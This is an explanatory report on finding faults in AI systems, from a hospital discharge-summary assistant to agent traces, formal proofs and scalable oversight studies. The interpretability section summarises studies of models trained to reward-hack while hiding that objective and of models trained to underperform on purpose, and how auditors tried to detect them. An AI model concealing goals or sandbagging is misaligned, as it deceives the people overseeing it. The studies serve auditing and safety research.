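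The engineer suspects that the search tool's description misleads the model. An update 30 days earlier moved dose changes from notes to charts, but the description still says that notes contain all current medicines. She tests one change at a time so that she can tell which one matters. When she makes the tool return charts on every search, all 20 runs give 5 mg. When she undoes that and corrects only the description, 19 of 20 do. The outdated description explains most of the fault, but returning the charts every time is the safer repair.

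The engineer tests the repair on the original record, the minimal case and older cases that the assistant got right before the repair, because repairs can cause new faults. For example, if the ward paused a medicine before an operation, the chart may show no current dose, and the repaired assistant may leave the medicine out without telling the family doctor to restart it.

Finally, she searches for similar cases. The hospital has sent about 12,000 summaries since the update, and software can compare the doses in each one with the chart at discharge. Suppose it flags 90, and the two reviewers take nine hours in total to check them and confirm that 30 contain a wrong dose. The search has to go beyond ramipril, because the same cause could affect any medicine that changed during a stay. It could also affect anything else that staff record only in charts, such as a new allergy, and a comparison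 of doses would miss that.

### What the reviewer needs access to

Each step depends on access that the hospital has to arrange in advance.

| Access | What the reviewer receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, prompt, search tool and drug guide in use on any given day | Reproducing the fault and finding the update that introduced it |
| Logs | Each search request, prompt and output, with the time | Locating the component that failed |
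| Data lineage | A record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it | Tracing 10 mg to the admission note and finding other drafts that used outdated notes |
| Test sets | Cases with known right answers, including past faults | Checking that a repair works and breaks nothing else |
| Ability to rerun | A copy of the assistant, separate from the live one | Changing one thing at a time without risk to patients |
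| Access to the model | Its internal values and, where possible, its training data | Investigating faults that begin inside the model |

Much of this evidence can come from automatic records. Nirujan and colleagues mention records of where data sets came from, training settings, software components, validation results and decisions made in use. They found that the mechanisms proposed in their 44 studies rarely connect warnings from a live system with records of how engineers built it. Without that connection, the invented hospital might know that dosing errors had risen but not which update to suspect.

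Ordinary computer monitoring can't replace these tools. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can become less accurate when its data change, even while processor and memory use look normal.

A hospital that buys its assistant may get only a connection through which it sends text and receives answers. This makes it hard to inspect a search request and impossible to inspect the model's internal values. The supplier may also withdraw an old version before anyone has finished investigating it. Before signing the contract, the hospital should therefore negotiate what it can access and how long the supplier will keep old versions. Logs contain patient data, so the hospital has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

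### Whether interpretability tools find planted faults

The ramipril fault began outside the model. For faults that begin inside a model, researchers have developed interpretability tools, which are meant to show how the model turns its input into an output. The clearest way to test such a tool is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people can find it using the tool, because the researchers already know what the fault is.

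Early results were discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading signals, such as a blurred background that appeared with a particular label. They tested three kinds of explanation, including attributions, which highlight parts of the image. The explanations were ineffective for detecting the misleading signal when the user did not already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not.

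In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image model, each of which made the model give a wrong answer. They tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers, and the methods often failed to highlight them. A reviewer looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task, because they would not already have images that contained the trigger.

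In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to get high scores from reward models (the systems that score answers during training) by exploiting flaws in their scoring. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal values and training data, and all three found the objective, using interpretability tools, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

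The result supports giving reviewers deeper access, but with only one failed team, it is weak evidence of how much that access helps. The successful teams had both the internal values and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The training data included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, which gave the teams something to search for. There may be no such documents when a fault arises by accident.

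Later auditing games have had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent investigating the model with the hidden objective found that objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team could not reliably identify them, even with access to the models' internal values. Training the models on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

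For a hospital, these results suggest using interpretability tools to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the input or the model. An interpretability report that shows no fault is weak evidence that the system has none.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and the visible mistake can come long after the step that caused it. A trace records the agent's steps, messages and tool calls in order. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step in the trace that caused a failure and, when several agents work together, the agent responsible.

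A precise definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step *t* is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The definition matches the hospital engineer's test, in which she changes one thing and sees whether the fault disappears.

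Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a data set called Who&When. Three experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, to label the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They worked from the logs without rerunning each corrected step, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers then asked language models to do the same. Giving the model the whole log worked best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), while going through the log step by step worked best for finding the exact step (14.2%). Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step was close to zero.

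The results were more useful in aggregate. In the one hand-built system examined this way, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though the methods were often wrong about individual failures. A hospital could use such a tool to decide which component to examine first, even if it would not trust the tool to explain an error in one patient's summary.

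In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of identifying both the location and the type of errors in a trace. They had experts label 841 errors in 148 traces, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The errors were in reasoning (such as inventing a tool's output), planning (such as drifting from the goal) or execution (such as a tool with a wrong description). Execution errors were rare but can be especially hard for an agent to recover from. The best model scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software tasks.

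These scores have since risen sharply. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then lists the suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. They retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked a film at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. The method correctly traced the wrong answer to step 16.

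*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on TRAIL. Its method evaluates each step separately and also checks the run as a whole. The table compares both methods with the best results in the 2025 papers that introduced the two data sets, and with the simpler approach of giving a 2026 model the whole trace.

| Measure | Best result in the paper that introduced the data set | 2026 model given the whole trace | 2026 method that divides up the work |
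|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, right agent | 53.5% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When, right step | 14.2% | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL research tasks, right location and type | 18% | 15% | 62% |
| TRAIL software tasks, right location and type | 5% | 1% | 64% |

The last two columns use the same language model within each data set, so most of the improvement seems to come from the method. Dividing up the work also helps with long traces, since 23% of the software traces were too long to fit into a single input for GPT-5.4, the model used on TRAIL.

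Both sets of researchers tested their own methods, and Madvil and colleagues work for a company that sells such tools. Their accuracy figure is the share of *flagged* errors that match an expert's label. A TRAIL trace contains between five and six errors on average, so a tool that flagged one correctly and missed the rest would still score 100% on that trace. A hospital should ask the supplier what share of real errors its tool finds.

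The advantage on Who&When also depends on how precise the answer has to be. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the decisive error in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the same model given the whole log. If an engineer will read the surrounding steps anyway, the more elaborate method may save little time.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Labelling real failures is slow, so researchers have also built larger data sets by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the data set Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. The researchers know exactly where each error is, but a planted error can leave clues that a real failure would not.

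In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found several clues that reveal where an error was planted. In one system, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, without requiring anyone to read that reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read the traces, found it 58.8% of the time. Smaller models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

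Models without this training lost at most nine points, so they were not relying on that shortcut. This is somewhat reassuring about Deng and colleagues' method, which uses general models and found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 sampled runs from Who&When Pro. But the planted errors may still be easier to find than real ones.

Another data set, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural failures. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in each step did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors (66% to 48%) but much worse on the natural failures (20% to 55%). A hospital that tested the two only on planted errors would pick the wrong tool for real failures.

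Finding the faulty step in a long trace remains difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports finding the critical step in 24% of software traces that average about 120 steps. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46% of failures from automatically generated systems, but only 29% of those from hand-built ones. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the older model GPT-4o received a limited description of each step in TRAIL's traces. It came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of the traces and never found the exact step.

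An error in an agent's run may not be the cause of the fault, because the agent may correct an early mistake or never use its result. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 68% of 2,790 runs by research agents. The engineer should therefore test a tool's diagnosis by correcting the step it identifies and rerunning the agent from there.

### What helps people debug agents

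Few researchers have measured whether these tools help people. *AgentStepper* (2026) reports an experiment with 12 computer-science students and PhD candidates. Half used a debugger that steps through an agent's run one event at a time and shows each change the agent made to the code. The other half used ordinary logs. Participants had 12 minutes to find the bug in each of two faulty agents. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and 2 of 12 without it.

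The paper reports a statistically significant difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for the combined counts. The debugger also made little difference to how well people understood a run in general, with median scores of 67% and 64%.

The debugger might help when logs are wrong or incomplete. In one of the bugs, an agent tried to repair a program and its tool reported success, but the code had not changed. The logs contained the false report, while the debugger showed the actual state of the code. The hospital engineer would likewise need to see the documents the search tool returned, because the log entry "search completed" would not show that the chart was missing.

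The debugger also lets an engineer pause a live run and edit a prompt, a model's response or a tool's output before the agent continues. She could use this to insert the missing chart entry without changing anything else. Adding the debugger to each of three existing agents took about 40 lines of code.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that displays a trace as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about agents' runs, half with the diagram and half with ordinary logs. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs. These scores are much higher than those in the debugger experiment, probably in part because people could choose from a list of answers. An engineer with a real fault has to think of the possible causes herself.

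Yan and colleagues also describe a user whose agent failed to write a web page. The diagram showed three errors in red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two both occurred because nobody had given the agent permission to write files, a shared cause the user would have missed by fixing each error separately.

The user found the correct explanation in the agent's own closing summary. But in the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 users of coding agents, participants had questioned whether such summaries were reliable and preferred records of what the agent had done. A sensible compromise is to read the summary for ideas and check them against the recorded tool calls.

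### What engineers want from these tools

The people Yan and colleagues interviewed complained that logs show a failed command but not what led to it. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), the four interviewees similarly said that tools for maintaining models could show that something was wrong but often gave little help in finding out why.

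Some engineers have found that the cause of a fault is often in the data, for instance when the input has the wrong format. One engineer found that a model performed badly on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, so he or she collected more examples of such names and retrained the model. The engineer also used a script that recorded the details of every failure in a table, which made patterns easier to see. A hospital could do the same with few resources by having reviewers record the type of each error, the medicine and the source document.

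The interviewees wanted specific suggestions, such as reducing the learning rate (how much a model changes at each step of training) when the model's errors on test data kept rising. But they distrusted tools meant to test, debug and repair everything. One pointed out that such a tool has to make many assumptions, one of which will eventually fail. They preferred separate tools that they could adapt, with a person making the difficult judgements. All four interviewees were academic researchers, though one also had industry experience, so hospital engineers may have different priorities.

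### When there are too many alarms

Tools that flag problems can cause alert fatigue, in which people receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they begin to ignore the important ones too.

Suppose the invented hospital monitors 20 measures, such as the number of missing allergies and the length of summaries, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on any day. That averages one false alarm a day, or 30 a month. If real faults cause one alarm a month, 30 of the 31 alarms are false, and an engineer who investigates each one properly will soon have reason to stop investigating them.

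The hospital could require a measure to be abnormal on two consecutive days before it raises an alarm. If false alarms are independent from day to day, the chance of a false alarm from each measure falls to 0.25% (0.05²), and the hospital gets about 1.5 false alarms a month. This delays alarms by a day, which may be acceptable for a gradual rise in missing allergies but not for a tenfold overdose. The most dangerous errors therefore need their own immediate alarm.

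Longer runs are more likely to be wrongly marked as failed. By default, Madvil and colleagues' method marks a run as failed if any step fails a check. If a check wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, it will mark about 45% of sound 30-step runs as failed, and 91% of those with 120 steps. The method can instead mark a run as failed only when the share of failed steps passes a threshold, but it may then miss a run with one disastrous step.

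The hospital should record how often each alarm leads to a confirmed fault, and change or remove alarms that rarely do. The dose comparison that the engineer used to find similar cases would be worth running every day. Before the repair, it would have flagged about three summaries a day, one of which contained a wrong dose, and reviewers could have checked all three in 18 minutes.

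## Checking work that the reviewer could not have done

A clinician can recognise a wrong dose in a discharge summary because she could have worked out the right one herself. AI systems now also produce work that their reviewers could not have done, or could have done only with months of effort, such as proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. Reviewers can still check some of this work reliably, but they have to find out which parts before they approve any of it.

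### Sorting claims by how reviewers can check them

Reviewers should sort individual claims, because one document often contains several kinds. For each claim, a reviewer can ask three questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Can she settle the claim with a test that takes far less effort than producing the work?
2. Can she and her colleagues split it into parts that they can check and that together establish the claim?
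3. Will later events show whether the claim was right, soon enough to matter?

If every answer is "no", nobody can check the claim with the methods available. The table gives an example of each class from the invented hospital, where the assistant has drafted a summary of a patient's 64-document record.

| Class | Claim in the draft | How to check it | What the reviewer may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
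| Hard to find, easy to check | "Penicillin caused a rash four years ago" | Open the old note | "This is correct" |
| Checkable in parts | "The record contains no other allergies" | Read all 64 documents | "I checked these documents and found no others", with a list of any she did not read |
| Checkable only by later outcomes | "The patient is unlikely to return within 30 days" | Wait, and compare many such forecasts with what happened | "I checked the facts behind this forecast, but its accuracy is unknown" |
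| Not checkable | "An earlier scan would have prevented the stroke" | Nobody can rerun this patient's illness | "I could not verify this" |

Which class a claim falls into depends on the reviewer's time and access as well as on the claim itself. If she cannot open the old notes, she cannot check the penicillin claim at all. If she has only six minutes, she cannot read 64 documents, so she should sign only a statement that a search of the allergy fields and the older notes found nothing else.

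A single outcome reveals little about a forecast, since a patient with a 20% chance of returning could plausibly come back or stay away. Suppose the assistant gives 100 patients a 20% chance each. If the forecasts are accurate, about 20 should return, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. Staff can also distort the comparison by acting on the forecasts. If nurses phone the patients at highest risk and keep some of them well, the forecasts will look too pessimistic. Until the outcomes are known, the hospital should use the forecasts only for decisions where a wrong forecast would do little harm, such as who gets an extra phone call.

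The hospital should normally delete a claim that nobody can check. If a doctor wants to keep the remark about the earlier scan, she should present it as her own opinion and be ready to defend it.

### The redundancy dilemma

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review is incoherent for many of the tasks people now want to give to general-purpose AI. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean systems built on language models, which will attempt any task a user can describe in words.

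They compare these systems with narrow tools, such as one that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Researchers have measured how often such a tool is wrong. The officer who receives a score is not expected to check the calculation, but uses what she knows about the case to decide whether the score makes sense.

A language model that summarises the intelligence on a suspect does the analyst's work. To find an error in the summary, a reviewer must either know the correct analysis already, which makes the system redundant, or derive it independently, which repeats the work that the police bought the system to do. Relins and Birks conclude that the police can get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax the review.

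They recommend using narrow tools where possible. They also want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in their operations until researchers find ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

An officer using one of the narrow tools that Relins and Birks describe can't check a single risk score either, because it is a forecast. She can rely on it only because other people have carried out a system review, comparing many earlier scores with what happened. An organisation could do the same for a language model if it confined the model to one well-defined task and measured its errors. Relins and Birks doubt that this is possible for open-ended analysis, because there is no agreed standard of correctness, but there is one for the doses and allergies in a discharge summary.

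### When checking is cheaper than producing

*HAIF (2026)*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, takes the more hopeful view that a reviewer need not be better than the AI at producing the work, because verifying it is a different and generally easier task. Its example is a developer who cannot write an optimal sorting algorithm but can verify that one works.

Checking a result can take much less work than producing it. In the worst case, sorting 1,000 items takes at least 8,530 comparisons between pairs, while confirming that a list is in order takes 999. The developer must also check that the program has not dropped or duplicated any items. But these checks verify only one list. She needs a proof to show that the program will sort every list, and another to show that it is optimal.

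This answers part of the dilemma. A reviewer who could have done the work still benefits from a draft if checking it is quicker than writing one. In the invented hospital, a check takes about seven minutes on average, including time spent on drafts that reviewers send back, so the assistant saves clinicians time whenever writing a summary would take longer. When a short test exists, a reviewer can check the work even if they could not have done it.

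The reply does not hold for claims of completeness. To confirm that a summary of a case file leaves out nothing important, an analyst has to read the file, which may be most of the work of writing the summary. The reply also fails when competent people disagree about what a good answer is. Relins and Birks point out that an analysis can mislead through emphasis or omission even if every sentence in it is true.

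A quick test may also cover too little. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use, so somebody still had to read it.

Finally, the reply compares the effort of checking the work with the effort a person would need to produce it. An AI system may need only a few hours to write a proof that takes a specialist weeks to read. Checking the proof is still easier for the specialist than finding it would have been, but checking now takes most of the total time.

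*HAIF* concedes that AI will sometimes be more capable than every available reviewer. It recommends automated testing and formal verification in such cases, and says that a task should not be delegated at that level if no one can verify the result. The dilemma therefore holds for much of the intelligence analysis that Relins and Birks have in mind, but they are wrong to suggest that a reviewer must always know the answer or work it out independently.

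### Why 50 careful checks may not be enough

Splitting a long argument into steps makes each judgement easier, but small error rates add up. Suppose a reviewer judges each of 50 steps correctly 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. The probability that all 50 judgements are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To raise this to 95%, she would have to be right about 99.9% of the time on each step.

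If exactly one of the 50 steps is wrong, she has a 99% chance of noticing it, so the 61% is not her chance of catching a flaw. If all 50 are sound, she still has a 39% chance of objecting to at least one, and somebody then has to resolve the objection.

She must also check that the steps fit together, since two correct results do not help if the second needs a condition that the first never established. If the steps form a chain, there are 49 connections between them. If she judges those with the same accuracy, her chance of getting everything right falls to 37% (0.99⁹⁹).

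A second reviewer can help a great deal. If she also errs on 1% of steps, independently of the first, both will misjudge a given step only 0.01% of the time. If they resolve every disagreement correctly, they have a 99.5% chance of getting all 50 steps right. This chance will be lower if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

Mathematics is a good test of how far checking in parts can go, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. He had reduced the problem to a few thousand possible arrangements, and his programs ruled out the alternatives to the pyramid by solving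 about 100,000 optimisation problems.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The referees had run out of energy, and the journal published the proof in 2005 without the certainty it normally expects.

The referees' caution was reasonable. Even if each of the 100,000 calculations had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be nearly 10%. The referees also could not treat the calculations as independent, because one programming error could affect thousands of them.

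Hales responded by starting a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step. He and 21 colleagues completed it in 2014 and published *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* in 2017. During the project, Hales and his collaborators published corrections to the original proof, but its conclusion did not change.

The formal proof settled the question by greatly reducing what people had to take on trust. They mainly had to trust the small core of the proof-checking software, and to read the final statement and its definitions to make sure that it was Kepler's claim. They no longer needed to follow hundreds of pages or trust Hales's original programs.

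### What a proof checker establishes

Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. An author writes a theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A reviewer can therefore rely on a proof they could never have found.

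But the reviewer can rely on a computer-checked proof only for the formal statement it proves. Suppose a hospital programmer proves that every allergy on the assistant's list appears in the draft. If the list is empty, the statement is true and the computer accepts the proof, even if the draft omits the patient's penicillin allergy. The programmer should have written "every allergy in the patient's record".

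Mathematicians make similar mistakes. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose theorem concerned random quantities with an expected value of zero, given everything known beforehand. The formal version accidentally required the quantities themselves to be known beforehand. A known quantity with an expected value of zero is just zero, so the formal theorem covered nothing random, even though it broke none of Lean's rules.

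Such mismatches are common even in careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics (2026)* covers 50 theorems whose formal statements people had written and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team corrected before release. For seven others, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

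Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion (a kind of random movement) that depends on a network of 227 definitions and results. A reviewer has to examine only 14 of them to understand what the theorem means.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot found the right factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

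They also found discrepancies in a more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another differs in both content and proof.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, a reviewer could vouch for the theorem but not yet for the paper.

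Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Somebody therefore has to compare the two versions each time. The result concerns all possible texts and doesn't imply that a mathematician will struggle with any particular theorem.

| Question about a result | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the axioms? | Lean |
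| Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? | A mathematician who can read both |
| Is the argument in the paper correct? | A referee, or a formal version that follows the argument step by step |
| Is the result new, and does the paper credit earlier work? | A specialist who knows the literature |

Failure to credit earlier work can be a problem. Scientific American reported that after OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, experts complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

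Before relying on a Lean proof, a reviewer should run it herself and confirm that it contains no unproved assumptions, because Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms. She should then read the statement and the definitions behind it, and try a simple example to see whether anything interesting satisfies the assumptions. Trying an example would have exposed the problem with the theorem about random quantities that were all zero.

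### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. At five pages an hour, a specialist would need up to 40 hours to read one of them once.

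Fewer than half of the results had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) gives the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third. In *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Safal Aryal reports that he compiled 96 of the Lean projects himself while studying the structure of AI-written proofs. This gives confirmation from outside OpenAI that those projects compile, but he did not set out to compare their statements with the manuscripts.

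For the remaining results, readers have to check the argument in parts. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. But Xie found that no manuscript had been peer reviewed by 11 October, and that OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reviewer who checked only the two dependent papers might have found every step sound. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

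OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same report describes how Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

More errors are likely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research (2026)* describes a checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. Some of the 11 may not be from the October release, but the result is consistent with what Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American. He said that most of the October results would probably turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious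 ones.

Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Xie found no Lean version of this proof. In late November, nobody had verified it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). A number theorist whose own work the result had simplified said he did not know whether anyone understood it.

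This backlog may shrink quickly. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. By 10 November, there was also a formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had claimed a proof in 2013, but it eventually filled more than 500 pages and was daunting to check.

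Formalisation also exposes errors in human work. The company Axiom Math reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. A fair comparison should therefore not assume that published human work is free of mistakes.

In early November, outside mathematicians could not vouch for any part of OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reported that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists examined it. Once OpenAI published the text, reviewers could check it in parts. With a formal proof, they would mainly need to check the statement being proved.

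### Research without a mechanical check

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

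A reviewer can quickly confirm that an experiment's code runs and that the numbers in a report match its output, but it is harder to confirm that the experiment was the right one or that its results support the conclusion. The original authors were unusually well placed to judge this because they had already worked on the same questions. The people best able to verify the agents' research were those who needed it least, which is very close to the situation that Relins and Birks describe.

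Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Even so, the rejections are a reason not to accept research just because the software works. Such trials can also help an organisation decide how far to trust the same agents on questions nobody has answered yet.

When work addresses a new question, a reviewer could sign a statement that she reran the code, checked the data and found no mismatch between the results and the text. She should not sign off on the conclusion until another team has tested it with its own experiment.

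## Using AI to help the reviewer

A reviewer who lacks the time or skill to check an AI system's work can ask another AI system for help. The assistant might answer her questions, criticise the work, find evidence, or argue against a second assistant while she judges between them. Any of these could reveal a mistake she would have missed. But the assistant makes mistakes too, and she may find its advice as hard to judge as the original work.

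### Supervising a system that knows more

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term that also covers methods for supervising systems that outperform people on the task. At first, the main concern was a shortage of human attention. According to Bodkin and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone. The owner can easily tell them apart but does not want to be asked about every object on the floor.

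*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method for training AI on questions that are too hard for the supervisor. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and the improved AI helps with harder questions. The experiments used small algorithmic problems and a program in place of the person, so they did not show whether people can split up real questions well enough.

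To test whether an AI system helps people, researchers usually give non-experts questions whose answers experts know. The non-experts can consult the AI but not the experts. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the AI's ability should lie between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts should do better with the AI than without it, and better than the AI alone, because anyone can match the AI by accepting all its answers.

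### Questioning an assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people consult a language model in a chat while answering questions from exams in many subjects and a reading comprehension test. People who used the model did better than either people or the model alone. They reported asking for specific facts first, testing each possible answer separately and asking the model to explain its reasoning.

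*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps the successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. But harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that further questioning did harm.

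Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 chose the right one 75% of the time. The researchers taught participants the questioning strategies from the earlier experiment. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they could have scored 75% by copying its answers.

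In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Participants would have far fewer such clues if the model made the same mistake consistently.

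In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That group scored 73% and the others scored 74%, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI advice also scored 73%.

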